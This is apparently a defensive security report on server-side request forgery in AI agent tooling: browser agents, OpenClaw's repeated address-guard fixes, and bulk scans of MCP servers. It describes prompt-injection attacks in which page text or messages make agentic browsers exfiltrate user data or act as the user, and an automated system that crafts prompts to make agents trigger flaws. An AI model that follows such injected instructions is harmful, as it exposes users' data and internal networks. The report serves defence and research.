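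These prompts should stop the usual form of rebinding wherever a browser applies them, even though the browser treats the script as contacting its own site. According to Gower's summary, the check exempts same-origin requests only if the origin is trustworthy, which for a public website means that it uses HTTPS. An attacker's HTTPS page can't use the exemption because the local tool server would need a certificate for the attacker's domain. A plain HTTP page doesn't get the exemption and, under the same check, can't request permission either.

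The restrictions don't apply everywhere. Chromium's *Intent to Ship* states that they don't work in Android WebView, which many apps use to show web pages. Google (2025) promised to extend them to WebRTC, the technology behind video calls in the browser, but Chromium's *Intent to Prototype* (2025) named no release for this. Microsoft added the restrictions to Edge in version 143 but has no plans to apply them when the whole page moves to a new address.

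Users can also click "allow". Some websites have good reasons to contact local devices, and people who see the prompt often will probably answer it without much thought. Anthropic's study of permission prompts had a discouraging result, though it tested a different kind of prompt. Tool server developers also can't know which browsers their users have. Host and Origin checks and authentication protect users of every browser, so the prompt should be a backup.

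### What each defence stops

| Defence | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Running the guard on every redirect | An approved site forwarding the tool to an internal address | Rebinding between the check and the connection |
| Checking the allowlist on every redirect | Forwarding pages on permitted sites, for SSRF and for data leaks | Permitted sites that fetch other pages on their own servers |
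| Sending credentials only to their own host | Tokens and API keys reaching another site | The request itself, which still goes out |
| Pinning | A different DNS answer at the second lookup | Redirects to unchecked addresses, and proxies that look up names themselves |
| HTTPS with certificate checks on every hop | Most rebinding to internal services | Learning which ports are open, and internal services on names with valid certificates |
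| Host and Origin checks in a local tool server | Web pages that use rebinding | Other programs, which can write any header |
| Authentication in a local tool server | Web pages and programs without the token | Anyone who steals the token |
| Using stdio for a local tool server | All connections over the network, including from browsers | A tool server that is itself malicious |
| Browser permission prompts | Most requests from public pages to local addresses, in Chrome, Edge and Firefox | Users who click "allow", Android WebView, and types of connection the browser doesn't cover |

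## Agents that drive a full browser

A fetch tool opens each connection from code its author wrote, so the author can put the address guard at the point where the connection opens. A browser tool starts a full browser, such as Chrome, and lets the model open pages, click, type and read the result. Agents need one for the many sites that build their text with scripts or put it behind a form. But with a browser, the tool's author loses control over most of the requests that leave the machine.

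### One page, many requests

When the model opens a news article, the browser requests the article and the images, fonts, scripts and embedded pages it refers to. None of these requests goes through the model. Scripts can send more requests while the page stays open, and one click can move the browser to a different site. Some traffic takes less familiar routes, such as WebSocket connections and service workers, which are background scripts that a site installs in the browser to handle its requests. The browser also looks up every host name itself, so a guard that pins an address in the tool's code doesn't affect where the browser connects.

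Open WebUI, a self-hosted chat interface, had three flaws of this kind between June and September 2026. It doesn't normally load pages in a browser, but an operator can switch it to Playwright, Microsoft's browser automation library. Anyone with an account can then submit a URL and get back the rendered page's contents.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-54018* (2026) describes the June flaw, in which the loader checked the IP address of the submitted URL but the browser then followed redirects to internal addresses. Version 0.9.6 fixed this by pausing each browser request and deciding whether to let it out. But as OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3653* (2026) points out, "a browser page is not a single request", and this version checked only requests for a main document. A page's scripts could therefore still contact internal addresses.

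Version 0.11.0 checks every request, fetches it with automatic redirects turned off, checks each redirect and passes the result to the browser. It also blocks service workers and WebSockets, whose requests had never reached the interception code. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-87996* (2026) describes a remaining gap. The loader looked up a host name to check it and the browser then looked it up again, which made DNS rebinding possible. Version 0.11.1 closed the gap in September.

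The advisory for the August flaw warns that a user could read replies from internal services, but the person who reported it tested the interception code with stand-in requests and did not run a hostile page in a real browser. The test proves that the code skipped the check, but not how much a page could have read, because browsers normally stop a page's scripts from reading another site's replies. DNS rebinding gets around that rule, though, and the loader was open to rebinding at the time. The score of 7.7 also assumes that an attacker could change nothing on the internal network, which seems optimistic because a single GET request removed a user in TicketOracle.

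The browser in the tool server mcp-webresearch would open loopback and metadata addresses because, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-65056* (2026), the server's page-opening tool checked only the URL's protocol. That check blocks URLs for files on the local disk but allows any internal service that answers over HTTP. The flaw's score is 8.3, partly because it exposes data on systems other than the tool server. VulnCheck's advisory lists every version up to 0.1.7 as affected and names no fixed version, so anyone who still runs it has to restrict the browser's network access from outside the tool server.

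Software around the browser can make requests too. PlaywrightCapture, a library for recording web pages, has an option that stops captures from reaching internal addresses. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-73210*, the library downloaded each site's icon with separate code that the option did not cover, so a page could give an internal address as its icon's location. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, has also had browser security advisories.

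### Browsers on company servers

Many AI products run browsers on their own servers to search the web, read pages or take screenshots. In a February 2026 white paper, Li and Wang, security researchers at Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, report that in some of the several such products they tested, a malicious page could run the attacker's code on the server. Together, the affected products have more than a billion users.

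Code execution on the server is worse than SSRF because the attacker can scan the internal network, read credentials stored on the machine and send the metadata service whatever headers it requires. Guards in the tool's code won't detect any of this. If several users share a browser, the attacker can also change what other users' agents read.

Li and Wang blame outdated browsers, disabled sandboxes and weak separation from internal networks. Desktop Chrome normally updates itself within days of a fix, but server teams often freeze a version so that pages keep rendering the same way. Attackers can then exploit flaws that Google has already fixed and made public. Three of the four cases in the white paper involved Chrome versions 120 to 122, whereas the researchers ran their own performance tests on version 143.

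The browser's sandbox confines the processes that display web pages. Chromium's *Linux Sandboxing* explains that these processes run with few privileges because they handle untrusted input and are likely to be compromised. At least two of the four products had the sandbox switched off. Chrome often fails to start in a container that lacks the permissions the sandbox needs, and disabling the sandbox is the quickest way to get Chrome running.

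In the remaining case, the sandbox appeared to be on, and the researchers still reached cloud metadata through SSRF. The sandbox limits what a page's code can do to the machine, but it doesn't restrict which addresses the browser can contact. Li and Wang warn that browsers may be on the same network segment as databases, internal APIs and the machines that run the models, with no rules separating them.

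The researchers don't name the products or say how many they tested, and they chose the four cases as representative examples. Their white paper therefore shows that large companies have made these mistakes, but not what share of companies have.

Li and Wang propose removing unneeded browser features and limiting the damage if an attacker still breaks in. A browser that only extracts text doesn't need 3D graphics, video calls, PDF display or extensions. About 16% of Chrome's high-severity flaws from 2023 to 2025 involved graphics and about 23% involved the compiler that speeds up JavaScript, so turning both off would remove nearly 40% of those flaws, but script-heavy pages would run more slowly without the compiler.

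To limit the damage, the researchers propose giving browser containers access to the internet but not the internal network, making their file systems read-only, and destroying each browser after its task. They also released SEChrome, a free wrapper that watches the browser's calls to the operating system and blocks any file access or program launch not on an allowlist. It stopped every attack they tried with published Chrome flaws. On three standard benchmarks, the version that filters calls inside the Linux kernel slowed the browser by less than 2%, but it needs a broad privilege that some managed container services may not grant. Another version runs almost anywhere but slowed the browser by 11% to 33%.

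The developers ran these tests on their own tool, and the tests concern code execution. For SSRF, the network rule provides most of the protection. Operators first have to find all their browsers, including the background crawlers and screenshot services on Li and Wang's checklist. They can then verify the rule by trying to reach the metadata service and a few internal services from inside each browser's container.

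### Browsers on a person's own computer

An agentic browser is an ordinary browser with an agent built in. It runs on the user's own machine, so there is no server in the middle whose operator could filter the requests. GitLab's *CVE-2026-70480* (2026) describes a related flaw in Open WebUI. One user could post a chart in a chat that made another user's browser send requests, and protections on the server had no effect because the requests came from the viewer's computer.

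The agent also works inside the user's session, the browser state that identifies the user to each site. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) studies how text on a page can make such an agent approve access not mentioned in the user's task. Some devices on the local network, such as a home router or an office printer, may not require a password.

*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published in January 2026 by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, describes attacks on several agentic browsers. The researchers did not name the products because the affected vendors declined coordinated disclosure. In one attack, text on a web page made the agent collect data from another site where the user was logged in and send it out. This worked because the browsers automatically attached the user's cookies to the agent's requests. In another, the agent silently logged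 the user into the attacker's account, where the user might enter private information. A malicious direct message on Instagram made an agent leak the user's contacts or parts of their messages.

None of these demonstrations targeted an internal address. But Trail of Bits argues that an attacker can use the agent to compromise any data or service the user's browser can reach, which on an office computer includes the intranet. It also notes that many agentic browsers use versions of Chromium weeks or months behind on security fixes, the same weakness that Li and Wang found on servers.

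The same-origin policy, which stops a script on one site from reading another site's pages, doesn't prevent an agent from reading a page on one site and then acting on another as the user would.

Two studies suggest that the problem is common. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, a University of Washington study of seven agentic browsers, found that their designs varied widely. In the least restrictive, a successful prompt injection could let an attacker steal content from other sites or act on them as the user. The researchers carried out a full attack on ChatGPT Atlas and found that several other browsers met the preconditions for one. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that agentic browsers frequently moved data between sites in violation of the policy, even without an attack.

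Trail of Bits proposes extending the policy to the agent. The browser would keep a list of the origins whose content has entered the conversation and apply these rules:

- If the list is empty, the agent may request any address.
- If the list has one origin, the agent may send requests only to that origin.
- If the list has several origins, the agent may send no requests, because nobody can tell which of them influenced the model.
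- Each file counts as a separate origin. A web search counts as several, so the agent may search only while the list is empty.

These rules would greatly limit SSRF. Once the agent has read a stranger's web page, it can no longer open the home router, which has a different origin. If the user starts by asking about an intranet page, instructions hidden in that page can't make the agent send its contents to an outside site. However, an origin is based on a name, not an IP address, so a hostile domain keeps the same origin when it uses DNS rebinding to point at the router. The browser would need to check addresses too.

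Trail of Bits' rules would severely limit agents because they forbid working across sites. Google points out that agents need to do this, for example to collect ingredients from one site and fill a shopping cart on another. Chrome instead limits its agent to origins that Google Cloud describes as strictly relevant to the immediate task. A shopping task gives no reason to include a router, so this should also help against SSRF, as long as injected text can't influence which origins count as relevant. Wang and colleagues built a compromise into an open-source browser, which asks the user for approval when the agent sends data to a different origin.

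*SPIDES* (2026) raises the more basic objection that origin is a poor guide to whether moving data is safe. Some transfers between sites need no approval, while some within a single site do harm, such as copying a user's private recovery email address into their public profile on the same social network. Trail of Bits' own Instagram attack supports this point. The researchers found that an agent with access to Instagram's chat could leak the data through it, which their one-origin rule would permit. The objection matters much less for SSRF, because the target is nearly always on a different origin from the malicious page.

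A quicker fix from Trail of Bits is to run the agent's web tool in a separate browser with none of the user's cookies, history or stored data. The agent then can't act as the user on a site unless the user logs in there again, which removes much of the convenience that attracts people to these browsers. A separate browser on the same computer also uses the same network connection, so the agent can still open the router's settings page.

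The browsers' local network prompts may not fill this gap. When an agent opens an internal page, it navigates the whole page to a new address, and Edge's prompts don't cover that case.

### What each control leaves open

**Request interception** has to cover every type of request, not only the pages the model opens. Playwright's *BrowserContext* warns that interception does not catch requests handled by service workers, and recommends blocking those workers. WebSockets need a separate handler, which covers only connections created after the developer sets it up. Interception also turns off the browser's cache, so pages load more slowly. Even complete interception misses anything the tool downloads outside the browser, and an attacker who takes over the browser can bypass it.

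Playwright's MCP server, which gives agents a browser, has settings for permitted and blocked origins. Playwright's *Configuration* says these settings are "not a security boundary" and don't affect redirects. Playwright's *Networking and Security*, an older page, warned against ever using the tool to browse untrusted web content, which would rule out most of what agents do with it.

**A filtering proxy** can check all the browser's web traffic in one place, including requests that interception would miss. According to Chromium's *Proxy support in Chrome*, Chrome always leaves the name lookup to the proxy when it uses an ordinary HTTP proxy. The proxy can therefore check the resolved address and pin the connection to it.

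This arrangement has a serious gap because Chrome by default bypasses the proxy for loopback and link-local addresses, and the metadata service has a link-local address. An operator can override this exception unless a script chooses the proxy. Chromium advises caution when doing so because browsers give extra trust to pages on the local machine, but that matters little if the operator runs the proxy and it refuses those addresses. A sample proxy setting in Playwright's documentation also exempts the local machine and a company's internal domain, so a developer who copied it would let the browser connect directly to places the proxy should block.

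A proxy that doesn't decrypt HTTPS traffic can read the host name but not the rest of the URL, so it can't stop an agent from putting private data in the path of a permitted site's URL. Chrome also can't send UDP traffic, which video calls typically use, through a SOCKS5 proxy, so operators should turn off video calls or block UDP. A compromised browser can ignore its proxy settings, and only network rules that block every other route out will stop it from bypassing the proxy.

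Starting a fresh browser for each task prevents a malicious page from leaving anything behind for the next task. Playwright's tool server can keep the browser's profile in memory instead of saving it to disk, but its option to share one browser context among several clients removes that separation. If attackers may have run code on the machine, the operator has to replace the whole container, not just the profile. A fresh browser has the same network access as the old one, so it doesn't prevent SSRF within a single task.

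**Keeping credentials away from the browser** limits what a forged request can do, but it doesn't protect an internal service that has no password. The browser shouldn't have the user's cookies, a cloud role or keys in its environment unless the task requires them. Playwright's tool server can hide chosen secrets from the model and fill them into pages itself, although its documentation describes this too as a convenience and not a security boundary.

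**The browser's own sandbox** should stay on, and the browser should be kept up to date. If Chrome won't start in a container, Li and Wang advise fixing the container's permissions. A tailored system-call profile is safer than the broad administrative privilege they also suggest, because container platforms withhold such privileges partly to prevent escapes. The sandbox makes it much harder for a malicious page to take over the server, but it doesn't stop the browser from opening an internal page when the agent requests one.

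## A case in full: the repairs to OpenClaw's address guard

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that runs on its user's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as Signal and Telegram. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released the first version in November 2025. The agent can search the web, fetch pages, drive a browser and download files to send in a chat, so many parts of its code request addresses. Between January and June 2026, its developers repeatedly repaired the address guard, often after outside researchers reported holes in it, and public advisories record the repairs.

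### One trusted user per agent

OpenClaw's central program, the gateway, connects the messaging apps, the model and the tools. In May 2026, OpenClaw's documentation assumed one trusted operator per gateway and warned that the gateway does not protect its users from one another. By July, OpenClaw also allowed for a team whose members trust each other. Operators can now give teammates roles with different powers, but OpenClaw calls these "collaboration guardrails, not tenant isolation" and recommends a separate gateway for each customer or organisation.

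Under this model, SSRF is a problem only when someone other than the user influences the address, for instance through a web page the agent reads or a message it answers automatically. It matters more on a company server than on a home laptop, and Steinberger writes on OpenClaw's blog that companies now run the program in production.

OpenClaw's security policy excludes prompt-injection reports from the bounty process and treats exposure to the public internet as out of scope, according to OSV's *GHSA-8cp7-rp8r-mg77* (2026). Yet injected text is the most likely way for a stranger to get an internal address into a tool call. The developers still repaired the guard when researchers got past it.

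### Downloads that skipped the guard

The earliest repair, in version 2026.1.29 (OpenClaw's version numbers begin with the year and month), was to the function that checks host names for the fetch tool. GitLab's *CVE-2026-6011* (2026) scores the flaw at 5.6 and describes an attack as difficult, but it attributes the problem only to "some unknown functionality" of that function. The most likely cause is a gap between looking up a host's address and connecting to it. OpenClaw's blog explained in May that the developers at first validated each URL before fetching it, which left room for DNS rebinding. That attack depends on timing, which would explain the difficulty rating.

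The code that downloaded attachments had no guard. Miggo (2026) describes how an attacker who could influence an attachment's URL could make the gateway download from an internal service and send the result out as a file. The attacker needed no other feature to get the data out. Version 2026.2.2, published on 4 February, added address checks, pinning and redirect handling. OSV's *GHSA-wfp2-v9c7-fh79* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 5.9 under CVSS 3.1 and 6.9 under CVSS 4.0.

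The tool that loads images for the model also fetched any address, until the same release sent its requests through the shared guard. OSV's *GHSA-56f2-hvwg-5743* (2026) scores that flaw at 7.6. The attachment flaw's score of 5.9 is lower partly because it was rated hard to exploit, although the attacker seems to need much the same influence over a URL in both cases.

OpenClaw connects to each chat service through an extension with its own code for logins and files, and several extensions left out the same check. The optional extension for Tlon, a messaging app, let a user supply the login server's address and requested it unchecked. OSV's *GHSA-pg2v-8xwh-qhcc* (2026) scores this flaw at 8.3 and 6.3 on the two scales. The fix in release 2026.2.14 blocks private addresses unless the operator opts in, according to GCVE's *GHSA-pg2v-8xwh-qhcc* (2026). The same release fixed the extension for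 Feishu, a workplace chat service. GitLab's *GHSA-x22m-j5qq-j49m* (2026) reports that this extension fetched strangers' URLs when sending media and when processing images in documents.

Developers had still missed other extensions. According to GitLab, several requested their configured addresses without protection until version 2026.3.25. In April, Corgea's *QQBot reply media URL handling could trigger SSRF and re-upload fetched bytes* described the same kind of flaw as February's attachment flaw, this time in the extension for the Chinese chat service QQ. Version 2026.4.12 sent that extension's downloads through the guard and added an allowlist.

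### Addresses the guard misjudged

Requests that did go through the guard could still reach an internal address if the guard misjudged it. Until version 2026.2.19, the guard did not recognise one of the formats for embedding an IPv4 address in an IPv6 one, so an internal address in that format passed as public. OSV lists the flaw with a score of 6.9. The developers added the missing format, moved host and IP checks into one shared function, and wrote tests with both private and public embedded addresses.

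The next release with a repair of this kind, 2026.2.22, fixed the guard's handling of ordinary IPv4 addresses. OSV's *GHSA-4rqq-w8v4-7p47* (2026) explains that the guard's list of private ranges omitted several special-purpose blocks, including one reserved for benchmark tests of network equipment. The advisory's text calls the severity low because an attacker needs a target in one of those unusual ranges, but its scores of 5.3 and 6.9 are both medium. The scores also reflect different harms. The older scale counts a small leak of data and no alteration, while the newer one counts a small alteration and no leak.

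Blocking the benchmark range can make the guard refuse every website for users of certain proxy programs, which answer every DNS lookup with a placeholder address, often from that range. By June, OpenClaw offered a narrow setting that permits the range for people who run such a proxy and trust it to enforce its own rules.

A researcher from Tencent's Zhuque Lab reported that the guard also treated four special-use IPv6 ranges as public. Corgea's *OpenClaw SSRF guard misses four IPv6 special-use ranges* rates the flaw as low severity, at 3.1, and lists it as fixed in version 2026.3.28. Each of these fixes added entries to a list of addresses to refuse. A guard that accepts only globally reachable addresses would have needed fewer fixes.

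Host names caused a similar problem. Operators can block hosts by name, but until 2026.5.26 parts of the program compared names differently, so an equivalent spelling of a blocked name got through. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-53859* (2026) scores this flaw at 6.0 on the newer scale and 6.5 on the older one.

### Search citations and proxies

OpenClaw's search tool returns citations whose links may redirect, and OpenClaw follows them to find the real page. According to Rapid7, it did this with a guard setting that allowed requests to private networks. An attacker who could influence where a citation redirected could therefore make the gateway contact internal services. Version 2026.3.1 fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-31989.

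Strict checking also had a gap, which the developers closed one release later, in 2026.3.2. OSV's *GHSA-8mvx-p2r9-r375* (2026), the advisory for CVE-2026-22181, describes how the guard looked up a host, approved its address and then chose the component that would make the connection. If the machine's environment named a proxy, the guard could choose one that sent the request through the proxy, without pinning. The proxy might then reach an internal address that the guard had never checked. The flaw affected page fetching and citation lookups and scored 6.1.

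Only machines with proxy settings were vulnerable, but such settings are common in companies. A developer testing the guard on a laptop without a proxy would not have seen it fail. The repair keeps pinning for untrusted URLs and allows the proxy route only for addresses the operator controls, after an explicit opt-in.

### The browser tool

Pinning inside OpenClaw's own code does not control the connections Chrome opens, and from April most of the advisories concerned the browser tool.

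The first involved clicks and other interactions, which could take the browser to a new address without the check OpenClaw made when the model asked to open one. OSV's *CVE-2026-41912* (2026) gives this a severity score of 4.8 and lists a fix in version 2026.4.8. GitLab's *GHSA-vr5g-mmx7-h897* (2026) includes the developers' reminder that OpenClaw is a "user-controlled local assistant" and that the advisory assumes no boundary between customers.

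Version 2026.4.10 fixed a DNS rebinding flaw, CVE-2026-43582. OpenClaw resolved a host name to check its address, but Chromium looked the name up separately and could connect to a different address. According to Corgea's *OpenClaw*, the browser now refuses any host name that is not on an allowlist when the operator has set a restrictive policy. This closes the gap without controlling Chromium's lookups, but an agent under that policy can open only the named sites its operator has listed. Watchstack's *openclaw* lists the flaw with a severity score of 4.9.

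Two advisories later that month involved less visible routes into the browser. GitLab's *GHSA-527m-976r-jf79* (2026) records that the code for interacting with an existing browser session skipped the SSRF policy. The other advisory concerned discovery, in which OpenClaw asks a browser for the address of its control connection and then connects to it. A hostile reply could contain an internal address, much as a redirect can. Cybersecurity Help's *Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) in OpenClaw* (2026) rated that flaw low.

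The browser's default policy was also too loose. Until 2026.4.14, it could allow navigation to private networks that operators expected it to restrict, which exposed internal services and metadata. OSV's *GHSA-53vx-pmqw-863c* (2026) scores this flaw, CVE-2026-43527, at 7.7 and 6.9. The new default blocks private networks unless the operator opts in. OpenClaw controls the browser over loopback, so the developers also had to adjust that connection for the stricter rule.

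In May, clicks were a problem again, because some browser actions could trigger navigation after the initial check, and a later command that runs a script in the page could read what the browser had reached. GitLab's *CVE-2026-53812* (2026) gives the fixed version as 2026.5.18 and adds that running scripts remains an intended feature for trusted operators on permitted pages. Version 2026.5.26 then repaired the tool's snapshot function, which had not checked the page the browser ended up on. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-62227* (2026) lists the affected versions as starting with 2026.4.14, the release that tightened the default. That release may have introduced the flaw, or the missing check may have been there already and only broken the rules under the new default.

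Discovery needed another repair in 2026.6.6 because it still accepted control addresses that the policy blocked. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-62197* (2026) gives this flaw scores of 6.3 and 8.5, well above April's "low" rating for the same feature.

### Five kinds of failure

The 21 flaws fall into five kinds.

| Kind of failure | Flaws | Where, with the version that fixed it |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 6 | Attachments and image tool (2026.2.2); Tlon and Feishu (2026.2.14); other chat extensions (2026.3.25); QQ (2026.4.12) |
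| Incomplete classification | 4 | IPv4 inside IPv6 (2026.2.19); IPv4 ranges (2026.2.22); IPv6 ranges (2026.3.28); host names (2026.5.26) |
| Check and connection out of step | 6 | Fetch tool, probably (2026.1.29); proxy settings (2026.3.2); browser actions (2026.4.8 and 2026.5.18); browser rebinding (2026.4.10); snapshots (2026.5.26) |
| Second code path with other rules | 4 | Search citations (2026.3.1); existing browser sessions (April); browser discovery (April and 2026.6.6) |
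| Permissive default | 1 | Browser policy (2026.4.14) |

Some of these placements are debatable. A click that leads to an unchecked page could count as a second code path, for example, but most of the flaws would still lie where components met. In 16 of the 21, a tool or extension never called the guard, called it with different rules, or connected somewhere the guard had not approved. Six of those were missing checks, perhaps just from forgetfulness, and leaving them out reduces the number to ten, slightly under half. Only four flaws were in the code that recognises a forbidden address, which most developers would test first.

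Other reviews of OpenClaw found a similar pattern beyond SSRF. Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw and confirmed 24 flaws, none of them critical. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an automated summary of the project's own account, one recurring problem was that what the program did after an initial check didn't match what the check had covered. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) examined 180 security issues from OpenClaw's GitHub page and 162 Reddit posts, and concluded that the problems were recurring failures at trust boundaries, not isolated bugs.

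### One shared guard

The developers usually fixed a flaw by sending another part of the program through the same guard, as they did for attachments, images, Tlon and QQ. Both February classification fixes also merged scattered address checks into shared code. A mistake in shared code weakens every feature that relies on it, as happened with the unrecognised IPv6 format, but the developers can fix it once. With separate guards, someone has to find every copy, which can take a long time, as it did with the chat extensions.

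A shared function only helps if new code calls it. By May, OpenClaw had 148 automated rules that scan proposed changes for past mistakes, each based on an earlier advisory, report or review finding. These rules should work well for catching missing checks, because an unguarded download is visible in the code. They seem less likely to catch a click that sends the browser to an internal page, because the code for the click makes no obvious request.

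### Scrutiny and severity

OpenClaw's 21 SSRF flaws in about five months are hard to compare with other agents' totals because the project has attracted an unusual amount of attention. Steinberger reports 1,309 advisories filed between 10 January and 30 April, of which the project published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. In February, Fort's *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* described how AISLE's AI system had found 15 flaws in a couple of weeks. By March, *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) had 470 advisories to classify. A similar agent with two published SSRF flaws may have a better guard, or it may have had less scrutiny.

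The rejected reports are weaker evidence in OpenClaw's favour than they appear, because the maintainers decide which reports are invalid, using a trust model they wrote. Steinberger's examples do sound worthless, such as reports that an agent able to run commands can run commands. But a company that shares one gateway among people who don't trust each other might disagree with some of the rejections, although the documentation tells companies not to share a gateway this way.

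To exploit most of the published flaws, an attacker also had to influence a URL, and in some cases the operator had to have installed an optional extension, configured a proxy or enabled a browser feature. The July advisories describe attackers with "lower-trust access", which hardly exists when only one person uses the agent. As of June, Watchstack counted no OpenClaw flaws on the American government's list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. That is mildly reassuring, though a home user whose agent read a page from the router would probably never notice or report it.

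The two scoring scales treat these conditions differently. The May flaw in browser actions scores 7.7 (high) on the older scale. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw &lt; 2026.5.18* scores it at 4.9 (medium) on the newer scale, which has a separate field for conditions the attack depends on and distinguishes harm to OpenClaw from harm to the systems behind it. A person running OpenClaw alone on a laptop can reasonably go by the lower score, but an operator whose gateway can reach a metadata service or an unprotected database should use the higher one.

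### From the guard to a proxy

By May the developers had concluded that checks before the request were not enough. They wrote Proxyline, a component that sends the program's ordinary web traffic through a proxy, which decides at the moment of connection whether to allow the destination. Proxyline depends on this proxy to refuse internal addresses itself, whereas the proxy in the March flaw removed the protection because it simply forwarded requests.

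OpenClaw's *Network proxy* describes the proxy as optional. OpenClaw doesn't supply the proxy or copy its own address rules into it, so the operator has to configure them, and a range missing from those rules would recreate February's flaw in the proxy. A command tests whether the proxy allows a public site and blocks a temporary loopback service, but passing doesn't prove that every other range is blocked. Raw network connections and separate programs that the agent starts may bypass the proxy.

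By default, OpenClaw also lets loopback traffic connect directly, because it needs loopback to reach its own gateway and browser. The guard in OpenClaw's code is therefore still the protection against untrusted addresses on the user's own machine.

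## How common the flaw is in published tool servers

OpenClaw's flaws came to light because many researchers looked for them. Thousands of other repositories contain tool servers that few outsiders have read, and several security groups have scanned these in bulk. Their estimates of the share of servers with an SSRF flaw range from more than a third to a few in ten thousand, mostly because the groups counted different things.

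### BlueRock's 36.7%

The highest figure comes from the security company BlueRock, which reported in January 2026 that 36.7% of the MCP servers it examined were potentially exposed to SSRF. According to Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways*, BlueRock examined more than 7,000 servers. Since 36.7% of 7,000 is about 2,570, the 2,500 servers mentioned by the security company Bishop Fox are probably the same finding, rounded.

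It is less clear whether the 7,000 were running servers or published code. *OLD BUG, NEW DELIVERY* (2026), a post on a personal security blog, calls them publicly exposed, which normally means running servers that anyone on the internet can contact. *Update on Exposed MCP Servers*, from the security company Trend Micro's TrendAI brand, describes an earlier scan for such servers that found 1,467. That was nearly triple the previous scan's count, so 7,000 isn't impossible, but BlueRock may equally have scanned published code. The difference matters because a share of running servers would come closer to measuring what attackers can reach than a share of published code, which reflects the mistakes developers make.

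The 36.7% figure seems to count a behaviour, since Petri describes the common fault as fetching from the network without limits. By that standard, a fetch tool used at home to read recipes counts the same as one on a bank's network. People also tend to drop the word "potentially" when they repeat the number. The blog post's headline puts SSRF "in 36.7% of MCP Servers", and Bishop Fox writes of "systemic SSRF".

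### From 17,558 flags to 93 flaws

Oliveira and Fiser, in *Hunt Them All*, analysed about 19,000 open-source repositories for Trend Micro and checked a sample of the results by hand. They worked in four steps:

1. An agent running on Google's Gemini model read the code and reported 17,558 vulnerabilities.
2. The same model, now told to be critical, cut this to just over 15,000.
3. The researchers drew 2,287 of these at random and gave them to an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, which kept 438.
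4. They reviewed the 438 themselves and confirmed 93 as exploitable.

About 4.1% of the sampled flags survived. In more than half of the 438 flags, the agent had ignored the context, for example by reporting that an attacker could write to a database when the server already allowed writing. In another 17%, the agent reported only that the server had no login, which the researchers had told it to ignore.

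Oliveira and Fiser then apply the 4.1% to 19,000 repositories and estimate about 770 vulnerabilities, with a range of 600 to 1,650. But the 4.1% is a share of flags, not repositories, and there were about 15,000 flags, so the estimate should be roughly 610. The 93 confirmed flaws were in 68 repositories, and at that ratio 610 flaws would affect no more than about 450 repositories, or a little over 2%. The true number could be higher, because nobody reviewed the 1,849 flags that the Claude agent rejected. If the agent missed 40% of the real flaws, the researchers' own pessimistic case, the total rises to about 1,000.

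The most common confirmed flaws were SQL injection (26%), remote code execution (22.5%) and path traversal (19%), so SSRF can account for at most 19%. That would be about 115 flaws in 19,000 repositories, or well under one per 100, not counting any the agents missed.

*Stars Don't Save You*, TrendAI's follow-up study, matched its findings to listings in four directories of tool servers. It reports 4,982 security issues across 9,695 servers. Of these issues, 422 were SSRF, so at most 4.4% of the servers were flagged for it. The first study's manual review covered only 438 cases, so most of the 4,982 issues can't have been through it. If the 422 SSRF findings were confirmed at the same rate as the earlier sample, about 17 would be real.

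The follow-up is more useful for comparing servers, since false alarms matter less if they are spread evenly across them. Servers with many GitHub stars had about as many issues on average as servers with few. Frequent updates and a directory's "verified" badge also made little difference. SSRF was more common in popular servers, which are more likely to have features that fetch URLs. Someone choosing a web tool for an agent can't rely on any of these signals.

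### Flaws confirmed by a working attack

*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) requires much stronger evidence of a flaw. Its system first traces whether text supplied to a tool can reach, unchecked, a function that sends a request, runs a command or opens a file. It then starts the server, connects an agent to it and writes prompts meant to make the agent trigger the flaw. After each failure, it works out whether the agent chose the wrong tool or altered the argument, and rewrites the prompt. A flaw counts only if the agent calls the intended tool, the attacker's value arrives and something observable happens.

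The system found 106 previously unreported flaws among 39,884 repositories, and 67 have received CVE numbers. The published list has 66 entries, nine of which involve SSRF, including one in the search tool of a research server with 246 GitHub stars. If the same proportion held for all 106 flaws, about 14 would involve SSRF, or one for every 2,800 repositories.

This count is a minimum because the scan included only new flaws, couldn't properly test servers that depend on outside services, and covered only servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, which the researchers put at 84% of the total.

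Sun and colleagues report that their system missed ten of the 130 vulnerable servers in a test set, or 7.7%. However, the system itself had found the flaw in 67 of those servers. The researchers attribute the misses to types of flaw that the system does not look for, so all ten presumably came from the other 63, which would make the miss rate about 16%. Those 63 also included only servers that the researchers had managed to start.

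The study let the attacker adapt its prompts after a refusal, which TicketOracle did not. It tested five models as the target agent. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote the attack prompts, they succeeded on 83 to 88 of the 130 servers, depending on the target model. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most resistant, at 83. When Haiku had to write the attacks, it mostly refused, and at most two succeeded. So a model that refuses to write an attack may still carry one out if the request looks like ordinary work. These results combine SSRF with other flaws, and none of the five was a leading model when the study appeared.

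### Flags, flaws and harmful deployments

Sun and colleagues also ran two existing scanners on the 130 vulnerable servers and on 130 that two experts had judged free of these flaws. MCPSafetyScanner flagged 47 of the vulnerable servers and 56 of the others. Cisco's scanner flagged 35 of the vulnerable servers and 32 of the others. It uses a language model to read tool descriptions but not code, so it tends to mark powerful tools as dangerous and miss flaws in harmless-looking ones.

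With error rates like these, the share of servers a scanner flags is a very poor guide to the share that are vulnerable. Suppose 200 of 10,000 servers (2%) are vulnerable. Cisco's scanner would flag about 54 of those and 2,412 of the rest, or 24.7% of all the servers. If ten times as many were vulnerable, it would flag 25.1%.

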